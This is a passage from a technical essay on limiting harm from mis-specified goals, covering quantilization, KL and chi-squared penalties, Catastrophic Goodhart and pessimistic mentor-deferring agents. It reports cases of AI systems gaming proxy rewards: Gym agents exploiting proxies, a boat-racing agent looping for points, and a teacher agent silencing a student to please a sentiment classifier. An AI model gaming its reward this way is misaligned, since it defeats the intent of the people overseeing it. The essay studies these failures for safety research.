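Quantilization can therefore limit expected harm without our having to tell the goals apart. The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whichever of the trillion goals that fitted the scheduler's training record is used for the ranking. This bound holds only if the goal affects behavior solely through the ranking, and ensuring that for a goal inside a trained network is a separate problem.

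The bound also covers harm and nothing else. A scheduler that ranked timetables alphabetically would be safe and useless.

### What the bound needs instead

Developers don't need to know the goal to use quantilization's guarantee, but they do need to know that the base distribution's expected cost is low. It must be low enough to remain acceptable after quantilization, which can multiply it by as much as 1/q. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the requirement as a distribution that one could sample from many times without ever getting a bad output, and adds that nobody knows how to write such a distribution down. The natural substitute is a model trained to imitate what people do, but then the guarantee depends on the model's expected cost. If clerks never produce a disastrous timetable but a model of them does so once in 10,000 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could produce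 one every 100 tries.

The guarantee also requires an option to do the same harm whoever chooses it. A clerk who draws up a risky timetable may be ready to fix it, and the same timetable could do much more harm without the clerk there.

The system then has to sample at random. A scheduler that always used the same timetable, even an unremarkable one, would make it 1,000 times more likely than the clerks did. A satisficer can do this, since it accepts any option that passes its threshold and may accept the same one every week. Agents that maximize a weighted sum of score and closeness to human behaviour also tend to settle on one option. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that such an agent's possible losses have no limit when the options form a continuum.

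When a computer program ranks the options, developers can simply draw 1,000 from the base distribution, score them, and pick at random from the best ten. The best-of-n sampling in Gao and colleagues' experiments has a similar limit, because an option must be drawn to be chosen, and the chance of drawing it is at most n times its base probability. Picking the best of 100 therefore raises the expected cost at most a hundredfold, like a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Its choice falls on average at about the 99.0th percentile of the base distribution, slightly below the quantilizer's 99.5th. Either method needs a lot of computation when q is tiny, since selecting the top millionth takes at least about a million draws.

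### When the score also misses benefits

A score can overlook good effects as well as bad ones, and this affects whether a quantilizer is the best choice overall. Carey studies the question with what he calls a robust reward problem. An option's true value is the sum of an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which nobody did. (In the equation U = V + error, I is the error with its sign reversed.) The agent doesn't know I. It has a set of functions that I might be and a distribution D of human demonstrations, on which I averages at least −k. The reasoning is that good teachers may leave things out of their instructions but will then show them in practice. The agent must choose a strategy S that does as well as possible under the worst I that fits the demonstrations:

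maximize over S the minimum over I of E_S[U + I], where E_D[I] ≥ −k

This is a formal version of the situation in which any surviving goal hypothesis may be true. Each permitted I is a hypothesis about how the intended goal differs from the score, the demonstrations are the evidence, and the strategy must perform acceptably under every hypothesis they don't rule out. Carey's designer knows U, which is an advantage over the developers of a trained system. If the ranking uses a near-miss goal, that goal takes the place of U, and a different near-miss goal means a different I and perhaps a different k.

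The best strategy depends on how large the hidden harms and benefits can be.

| Hidden reward I | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm unlimited, benefit at most c | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Harm at most c, benefit unlimited | Optimizer or imitator, whichever has more | max U − c, or E_D[U] − k |
| Both unlimited | Imitator | E_D[U] − k |

Taylor's original setting is the top row with c = 0, where the score may miss harms but not benefits. The hospital with 100,000 timetables fits this setting. Its records overstated the saving by 50 days for one timetable in 1,000, so k is 0.05 days. Recorded savings in the top 10% average 9.96 days, and subtracting 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 leaves a guarantee of 9.46 days. Patients gain exactly that much because all the faulty timetables are in the top 10%, which is the worst case.

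Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can mask harm in the demonstrations. Suppose nine in ten timetables save patients a day and the other tenth delay them by nine days, but the records miss both effects. These effects cancel out on average, so the demonstrations show no net harm and k is zero. If the harmful tenth have the best records, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only from those timetables and causes nine days of delay.

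In the middle row, the harm has a limit. Suppose recorded savings range from 0 to 10 days with an average of 5, and no timetable falls short of its record by more than 2 days. Picking the timetable with the highest record guarantees 8 days. Quantilizing the top 10% guarantees only 7.5, because I could subtract 2 days from every timetable in that group and offset this in the average with large benefits among the timetables that the quantilizer discards. If the shortfall could be 50 days, the optimizer's guarantee would drop to −40, and imitating the clerks would give the best guarantee, 4.95 days (with k still at 0.05).

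If there is no limit on how harmful or beneficial an option can be, any departure from the demonstrations is a risk. A strategy that differs from D must pick some option more often than people do and another less often. The first could carry a huge harm and the second a compensating benefit, and the demonstrations would look no different.

So the case for quantilizing depends on the assumption that whatever good the score overlooks is limited. That is plausible for a clinic timetable, but much less so for a general-purpose system whose ordinary actions can have large consequences years later, some very good and some very bad. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses that Taylor found. The bound on harm alone still holds for such a system, but it is not reassuring if the base distribution already does a great deal of harm that only its benefits offset.

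### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection, and gave each a proxy that invites abuse.

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly. The proxy rewards being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The proxy rewards leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the player has to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. The proxy is the score in the game, which counts points from the trick in full.

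People supplied 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. The two contributors' counts for Hopper add up to 3,735, so one of Carey's figures must be wrong. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by their proxy score, kept the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, and trained a network to copy them. He compared the results with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

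In all three environments, the reinforcement-learning agents scored well on the proxy and badly on the real task. The Mountain Car agent stayed on the right-hand hill, the Hopper agent leaned forward until it fell over, and the Video Pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents every time. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger q improved on imitation only a little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, imitation beat quantilization by a modest margin.

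The theory would suggest nearly the opposite. Only Video Pinball has a guarantee, since the bumper trick is a pure hidden harm, whereas the hidden reward in the other two tasks has no upper limit. Carey mentions two possible sources of error, which are that the quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations instead of the distribution behind them, and that a trained network copies its examples imperfectly. Both are worse at small q. The top 1% of the Video Pinball demonstrations is about four games, compared with 38 runs for Hopper.

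The trained networks also differed from the quantilizer in the theorem. A network trained on ten good runs can do things that nobody did in any of them, and when it does, the 1/q ceiling doesn't apply. In Hopper, where quantilization worked best, the network used the average of its predicted movements at each joint instead of sampling from them. The experiments are decent evidence that copying the better demonstrations can avoid some abuses of a proxy, but they hardly test Taylor's bound. A reply in the comments on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organization, still describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

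### Many decisions in a row

Taylor's bound applies to a single choice, but a scheduler makes one every week. If it quantilizes each week separately, each timetable can be up to 1/q times as likely as it was under the clerks, so a sequence of T timetables can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.1, that limit reaches ten billion after ten weeks.

Suppose the clinic serves a northern and a southern district, and each week the clerks toss a coin to decide whose patients go last. Going last for one week does no harm, but going last every week for a year does. The clerks would do that to the northern patients only once in about 4.5 quadrillion (2⁵²) years. Then a scheduler takes over and picks from the top half of the timetables each week. If the timetables that put the north last have slightly better records, they fill the top half. The northern patients are then certain to go last all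 year, even though the clerks might have drawn up any single week's timetable themselves.

The scheduler could instead quantilize whole years. It would rank complete sequences of 52 timetables, or policies for choosing them, and sample once from the top fraction. The ceiling is then 1/q for the whole year, and at q = 0.5 the disastrous sequence has a probability of at most two in 4.5 quadrillion. But the scheduler has much less room to improve. Using q = 0.01 for the year, spread evenly over 52 weeks, is equivalent to discarding roughly the worst 8% of timetables each week.

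If each week's harm depends only on that week's timetable and the harms add up, the bound applies to each week separately. The total expected harm from weekly quantilizing is then at most 1/q times the clerks' total. In the two-district clinic, the harm comes from the pattern across weeks, so the assumption fails.

A less restrictive approach works for a Markov decision process, which describes a problem as a set of states that the system moves between. Suppose the score and the hidden harm both depend on the states the system visits. We can then compare the share of time it spends in each state with the share under a trusted reference policy (later time may count for less). If r is the largest of these ratios, the expected hidden harm is at most r times that of the reference policy, by the same short proof with states in place of options. The system can therefore choose the policy that maximizes

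expected score − η × r

where η is the average hidden harm under the reference policy. An algorithm can find such a policy in an amount of time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as with ordinary planning. The policy usually has to include some randomness, but if the weight on later steps falls by a constant factor each time, it needs to look only at the current state.

Whether this protects the northern patients depends on what the hospital includes in each state. If a state records only who went last this week, it doesn't show the harm, and the method doesn't apply. If it records how many weeks in a row the north has gone last, the clerks' policy almost never reaches 52 weeks, and the penalty on r keeps the scheduler away from that state too.

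Sampling whole policies can also fail when many policies on the list exploit the same error in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent whose reward signal is false in a few "corrupt" states, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. If there are many routes into the shower, most of the highest-scoring policies may be different ways of getting there, and choosing among them at random gives no protection. The paper's remedy is to pick policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states, then favour those with larger sets, since one corrupt state can affect them less. Everitt and colleagues consider this a theoretical construction unsuitable for practical use.

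In an experiment on a small grid, a simpler quantilizing agent wandered until it had visited every tile, then picked one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold and stayed there. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four uncorrupted tiles had a reward of 0.9. A standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and got an average true reward of at most 0.03. The quantilizing agent got between 0.50 and 0.62 with two uncorrupted reward tiles, and between 0.67 and 0.77 with four. These results are close to the 0.60 and 0.72 expected from choosing uniformly among the corrupt and uncorrupted reward tiles.

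With one honest tile, an even draw should average 0.45. The agent got 0.38 with a threshold of 0.2 but only 0.05 with a threshold of 0.8. Both thresholds admit the same two tiles, since the empty ones yield only 0.1, so the difference presumably comes from how the experiment implemented the agent.

Everitt and colleagues add that randomness helps only because an optimizer seeks out the corrupt states. If those states were scattered at random, an optimizer would be no more likely than any other agent to land on one.

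### Choosing q

If q is too large, the quantilizer includes many mediocre options, and if q is too small, only harmful options may remain. If every high-scoring option is harmful, no value of q helps and the developers need a different score.

In favourable cases, there is plenty of room between the two failures. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled around hitting the same targets, never finished a race, and scored only about 20% more points than a winning run. A quantilizer that gave up those extra points could choose among a wide range of winning runs.

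That example suggests setting the limit by score, such as by accepting any option within 10% of the maximum. This rule excludes mediocre options, but the maximum may itself result from an error. In the hospital with 100 faulty timetables, the highest recorded saving is about 60 days, and every timetable within 10% of it is faulty. Capping the score solves this if the developers know that some safe option reaches the cap. If the hospital counts any saving above 10 days as 10, about 10,000 timetables score within 10% of the maximum, and only 1% of them are faulty.

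Everitt and colleagues calculate a threshold from the share of corrupt states. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let f be the largest share of states that could be corrupt. They assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common: at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. A threshold of δ then admits at least a share 1 − δ of all states, so the chance of drawing a corrupt one is at most f/(1 − δ), and the expected reward is at least

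δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

The guaranteed reward is highest when the threshold δ is 1 − √f, where f is the maximum fraction of states that are corrupt. If at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward.

Carey's top row allows a similar calculation without assuming that good options are common. When the score misses harms but no benefits, the guarantee is E_Q[U] − k/q, and a developer can pick the q that maximizes it. The hospital can read the first term from its records, and k is 0.05 days. The guarantee is highest for roughly the top 3%, the same fraction that came out best when we knew which timetables were faulty, and the hospital can find this fraction without identifying any faulty timetables.

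If the hospital were confident that all the faults lay in the top 0.1%, it could discard that slice and quantilize the rest. This would work very well if the hospital was right, but it depends on detailed knowledge of where the errors are, and the bound holds without that knowledge.

They still have to estimate k. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes basing q on a generalization bound, a statistical limit on how much worse a learned measure could be on new cases than on those already checked. The system would then optimize less when its measure of value is less reliable.

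For example, if the hospital checks 500 timetables by phone and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that at most 0.6% of timetables are faulty. If it also knows that no error exceeds 50 days, k is at most 0.3 days. For ordinary records spread evenly between 0 and 10 days, the best guarantee is about 7.6 days, with q at about a quarter. Patients would actually gain about 8.8 days.

The hospital has to establish the 50-day limit independently of the calls. If a single timetable could do unlimited harm, no number of clean calls would bound k, and the hospital would have no basis for choosing q.

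## Does staying close to trusted behaviour keep near-miss goals harmless?

Developers of language models seldom quantilize. When they train a model to earn high scores from a reward model, their usual safeguard is a KL penalty, though some recent training omits it. The penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, typically a copy of itself from before this stage of training. The reasoning is similar to the case for quantilizers. The reward model may be wrong about unusual text, so the model being trained should keep to familiar kinds of text.

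### How the penalty works

Let B(x) be the probability of a text x under the reference model, P(x) its probability under the model in training, and U(x) its reward. Training looks for the P that maximizes

E_P[U] − γ × KL(P ‖ B)

The first term is the average reward, and the weight γ sets the price of departing from the reference model. If γ is 2, another nat of divergence has to bring at least two more points of reward. Without the penalty, the best policy would write the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. With the penalty, the best policy is

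P(x) = B(x) × e^(U(x)/γ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. How far the reward can shift the probabilities depends on γ. If two texts are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 2 points, the better one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other when γ is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when γ is 0.2.

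Best-of-n sampling limits departure differently, since no output can become more than n times likelier than under the reference model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each output when no two have the same reward. Let F be the chance that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than x, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner is x if all n draws score no higher than x but not all of them score lower, so

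P(x) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

The average departure is small too. Beirami and colleagues prove that the expression log n − (n − 1)/n, which Gao and colleagues used for the divergence, is an upper bound on it. The expression is nearly exact when every output is rare. But if the reference model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases.

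### What an average can hide

A KL penalty doesn't limit how much more likely any one option can become. Suppose the hospital's scheduler behaves almost exactly like the clerks but raises the chance of one disastrous timetable from one in a million to one in a hundred. That timetable is now 10,000 times as likely, yet the divergence is only 0.08 nats. The divergence is small because it averages over everything the scheduler does, and the scheduler rarely does anything odd. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't make any timetable more than 100 times as likely, yet its divergence is 4.6 nats, more than 50 times as much.

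If there is a limit to the harm a timetable can do, a small KL divergence still protects patients. By a standard inequality, the average harm can rise by at most that limit times √(KL/2), which is a fifth of the limit when the divergence is 0.08 nats. Without such a limit, whether a small divergence protects patients depends on the tail of the error.

### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

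Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the distribution of rewards under the reference model is heavy-tailed, then for any M and any positive ε, some policy has an average reward above M and a divergence from that model below ε.

The construction raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t and scales down the other probabilities to compensate. Because each of these rewards exceeds t, the change adds roughly c or more to the average. The divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of these rewards rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

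For example, suppose the errors in the hospital's records have no upper limit and exceed x days with probability 1/x³. The scheduler can raise the chance of an error above 1,000 days from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This adds 15 days to the average recorded saving and produces a divergence of 0.15 nats. It can instead raise the chance of an error above a million days from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000. This also adds 15 days, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

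By a second theorem, if real savings are light-tailed, their average must return to the clerks' average as the divergence goes to zero. The recorded saving can therefore grow without limit while patients do no better than before. Kwa and colleagues show that the result applies to language models, because a model writes by appending one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

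Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are also independent of value. The formula for the best policy shows why. With U = V + error,

e^(U/γ) = e^(V/γ) × e^(error/γ)

If error and value are independent, the second factor favours options with large errors, regardless of their value. Average value then rises as γ falls, just as it would with a perfect reward, and it rises without limit if V has no upper limit. But if the error is heavy-tailed, the average of the second factor is infinite for every γ, so the formula gives no policy and the penalized objective has no maximum.

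Kwa and colleagues find the same split for an agent that picks at random among options that score above a threshold, which is one way to model a satisficer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results for tighter selection follow the same pattern.

The assumption that error is independent of value can't simply be dropped. In one of their examples, value follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value and is never heavy-tailed, but only options of middling value can have large errors, so the expected value returns to zero as the threshold rises.

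### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's rewards for random strings and Starling's rewards for Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random strings were too, but nobody would use a source of random strings as a reference model.

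Sampling reveals little about extreme rewards, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method for finding adversarial inputs. The highest-scoring string had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's texts, but its probability under Llama was around e^−1340. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would gain 0.026 points of average reward while diverging from Llama by 13.35 nats, a very small gain for so much divergence. The search did not find the low-divergence exploit described in the theorem.

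This is mildly reassuring, but a light-tailed reward only makes a light-tailed error likely, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Later sources of reward may also behave differently. However, the theorem only proves that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a plain penalty would more likely drive up both reward and divergence than settle on one of those policies. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence at a fixed value. Once the reward is large, a system trained this way may gain more by exploiting errors more severely and letting the quality of its answers fall than by improving them.

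The theorem does not apply to bounded rewards, but bounding a reward can introduce a new error. If developers clip the rewards of a stock-trading agent, for example, it receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

The measurements also don't explain why the gold score fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on value, although OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why this kind of training has worked so well.

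### When the reference model is an imitation

All of this assumes that developers trust the reference model. In practice they trust people, and the reference model is a network that has learned to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that substituting this network for the people it predicts undermines the penalty.

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Training an imitator keeps KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(system ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits KL(system ‖ people). Suppose the clerks never close the waiting list to new patients, and their imitator closes it once in 10,000 weeks. KL(clerks ‖ imitator) is then only 0.0001 nats. A scheduler that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, but KL(scheduler ‖ clerks) is infinite because the scheduler sometimes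 closes the list, which the clerks never do.

One week in 10,000 may not sound like much. The worry is that a system seeking reward can find situations in which the imitator is far less sure of itself. The argument has four steps:

1. In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful imitator has to leave some probability on actions that people would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.
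2. A system that seeks reward can amplify that probability.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe, since "search for the actions with the highest reward and take them" is a short instruction.
4. An imitator that favours simple explanations will be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour in a new situation.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no real computer can carry out. It considers every hypothesis that a program can express and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. Let ξ be an imitator of this kind, U the reward that the system maximizes, and K(·) the length of the shortest program for something. Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now, and let v be any value below the highest expected reward the system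 could get. Then there is a policy π with an expected reward above v and

KL(π ‖ ξ) < [ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) ] / log 2

where d is a small constant. In words, once something new happens that a short program can recognize, the system can pursue reward almost perfectly for about as much divergence as it takes to describe the reward, the event and a target. (The last length is the hardest to interpret, but any simple pattern in the imitator's past predictions shortens it.) The bound covers everything the system does from then on, and nothing in it depends on how well people behaved.

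The proof resembles the problem of the hospital's surviving goal hypotheses. Any hypothesis about the clerks, such as "they book the oldest referral first", has a longer version that adds "until referrals first arrive in a monthly batch, after which they do whatever gives the shortest recorded waits". Both versions predict the same behaviour until a monthly batch arrives, so no amount of data from before then can separate them. If the added clause takes Δ bits to write, the longer version keeps at least 2^−Δ of the shorter one's weight. The imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of at least about 2^−Δ, and the scheduler can make the switch certain while diverging from the imitator by about Δ bits, which is within the bound.

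If Δ is 100 and the scheduler makes a million more bookings, the average is 0.0001 bits per booking, so a penalty calculated separately for each booking would barely reflect the change.

More data helps very slowly. As data accumulates, the simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex, meaning that it takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with that of your second month of life. They also mention that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

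Some other measures of closeness, such as total variation distance, do worse than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If developers limit it instead of KL, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of trusted people. A KL limit at least prevents the policy from taking actions to which the reference gives zero probability.

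### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned between 0 and 1 points for each student reply, depending on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Mixtral also served as the reference model. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

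An ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore designed a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

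With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5 points. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. These changes used up nats early on, but continuing the pattern once it was under way used very few. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't make the spacing change or reliably silence the student, but it used almost all of its budget moving in that direction.

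With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model does in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates.

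They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. With the total divergence budget fixed, they had less divergence per token, but the share of empty lines held steady at a budget of 10 nats and rose at 20. Developers who monitor only divergence per token could miss the effect.

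The experiment supports every step of the argument except the third. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian imitator, and a rude teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe. I would add that the budgets were generous by the standards of quantilization. Ten nats for 256 tokens allows as much selection as a quantilizer with q = 1/22,000. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chose among whole conversations, something Mixtral does in one conversation in 22,000 would happen in at most one in 220.

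### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues would instead change the imitator, using a design that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed in 2022. This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

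Suppose three hypotheses about the clerks survive, and referrals have just arrived in a monthly batch for the first time.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the oldest referral | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Phone the patient first | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Close the list | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask a clerk | – | – | – | 0.20 |

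This imitator gives no probability to closing the list, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the hypotheses and give it some. If the true description of the clerks is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the clerks do. So a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the clerks, which is what the penalty was supposed to ensure. The true description stays in the set permanently with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for membership is below δ times that description's prior weight.

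The requests become rarer, though perhaps slowly. The available theorem shows that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time. This would allow the probability to fall as t^−0.34, which still means about 14,000 requests in the first million decisions. The more serious problem is that nobody knows how to build the imitator efficiently. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying near human behaviour may limit a system that could otherwise far outperform humans.

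### Pessimism over the surviving hypotheses

An agent can apply the same caution when it chooses actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with many hypotheses about how the world works and what reward each action brings. It takes the most probable hypotheses until they cover a share β of its belief, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. This has the same form as Carey's robust reward problem, in which a strategy must do well under the worst hidden reward that fits the demonstrations. The agent hands a decision over to a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, when the mentor looks likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case, or when that worst case is zero whatever the agent does.

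Consider the hypothesis that everything will go on as before unless somebody closes the waiting list, after which all rewards will be zero forever. As long as nobody has closed the list, no observation can count against this hypothesis. If the agent's set includes it, closing the list has a worst case of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks its mentor. The same argument covers any event E that a reasonably fast program could detect, and the designers don't have to think of it beforehand. The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

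(1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the prior weight of the hypothesis that E ruins everything. If that weight is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires the agent to consider hypotheses that cover all but a hundred-millionth of its belief.

Even with this much pessimism, the agent comes to earn at least as much expected reward as the mentor, and over time it asks for help less and less. It can also depart from the mentor's behaviour. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one yields more reward, the agent comes to favour that one.

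Cohen and Hutter's agent is more cautious when it has many untested hypotheses, because any one of them can rule out an unprecedented act. But these hypotheses are about the world and its rewards, and the designers wrote the rule for consulting them. A scheduler that has learned to shorten recorded waits may have no such rule.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar result from a simpler agent. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying anything new and could lose a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

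A new event triggers it because the agent can't rule out that the event brings permanent ruin. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for some constant C, the optimizing part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has. Each extra bit in the description of E therefore doubles the L the designers need. The paper's bound on how often the mentor has to step in for safety also grows in proportion to L.

The agent also practises by occasionally following a randomly chosen mentor, which it does less often over time. In all but about T^(2/3) of its first T steps, it does at least nearly as well as its best mentor. The 2020 agent had no such rate, and its safety bound was looser.

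However, nobody can compute this agent's decisions exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so the handcuffs would rule out a cure for a disease if the cure were a simple, unprecedented event that no mentor could bring about. The agent might also build a successor without handcuffs.

### Limiting where a system goes

A system can reach an extreme state through a series of ordinary actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) demonstrate this in *Correlated Proxies* with a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, its actions stay close to the trusted ones, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no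 limit on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

They limit the states and actions that a system visits, as the quantilizing method for Markov decision processes does. But instead of penalizing the largest ratio between the system's share of time and the trusted policy's, they average the ratio over the system's own visits. That average, minus 1, is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Suppose the proxy U and the true reward V have a correlation of r under the trusted policy, and the system never visits a pair that the trusted policy never visits. Then, with each gain measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy,

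gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

For a single choice, a quantilizer has a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1. If the correlation r is 0.9 and scores follow a normal distribution, choosing from the top 20% guarantees a true gain of at least 0.59 standard deviations. Choosing from the top 1% gives a larger proxy gain, but the divergence also grows, enough to remove the guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, explains that the penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference when the correlation is weaker.

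A χ² penalty also closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found. In the hospital with unlimited clerical errors, the change with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100,000. The change with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100 million. The second exploit, which is rarer, therefore gets a smaller penalty under KL but a larger one under χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two approaches in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

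| Environment | Trusted policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

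With no limit, the system did worse than the trusted policy in every task. In the glucose task, the KL penalty on actions only brought it back to about where it started, while the χ² penalty achieved most of the possible gain. These results are favourable to both methods because each used the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, which a real developer couldn't look up. The χ² penalty is also harder to apply because it needs a second network to estimate how far the visited states have moved.

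For a chatbot that writes a single reply, limits on actions and limits on states are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ once developers trained language models as agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Can a deployed system stay on familiar ground?

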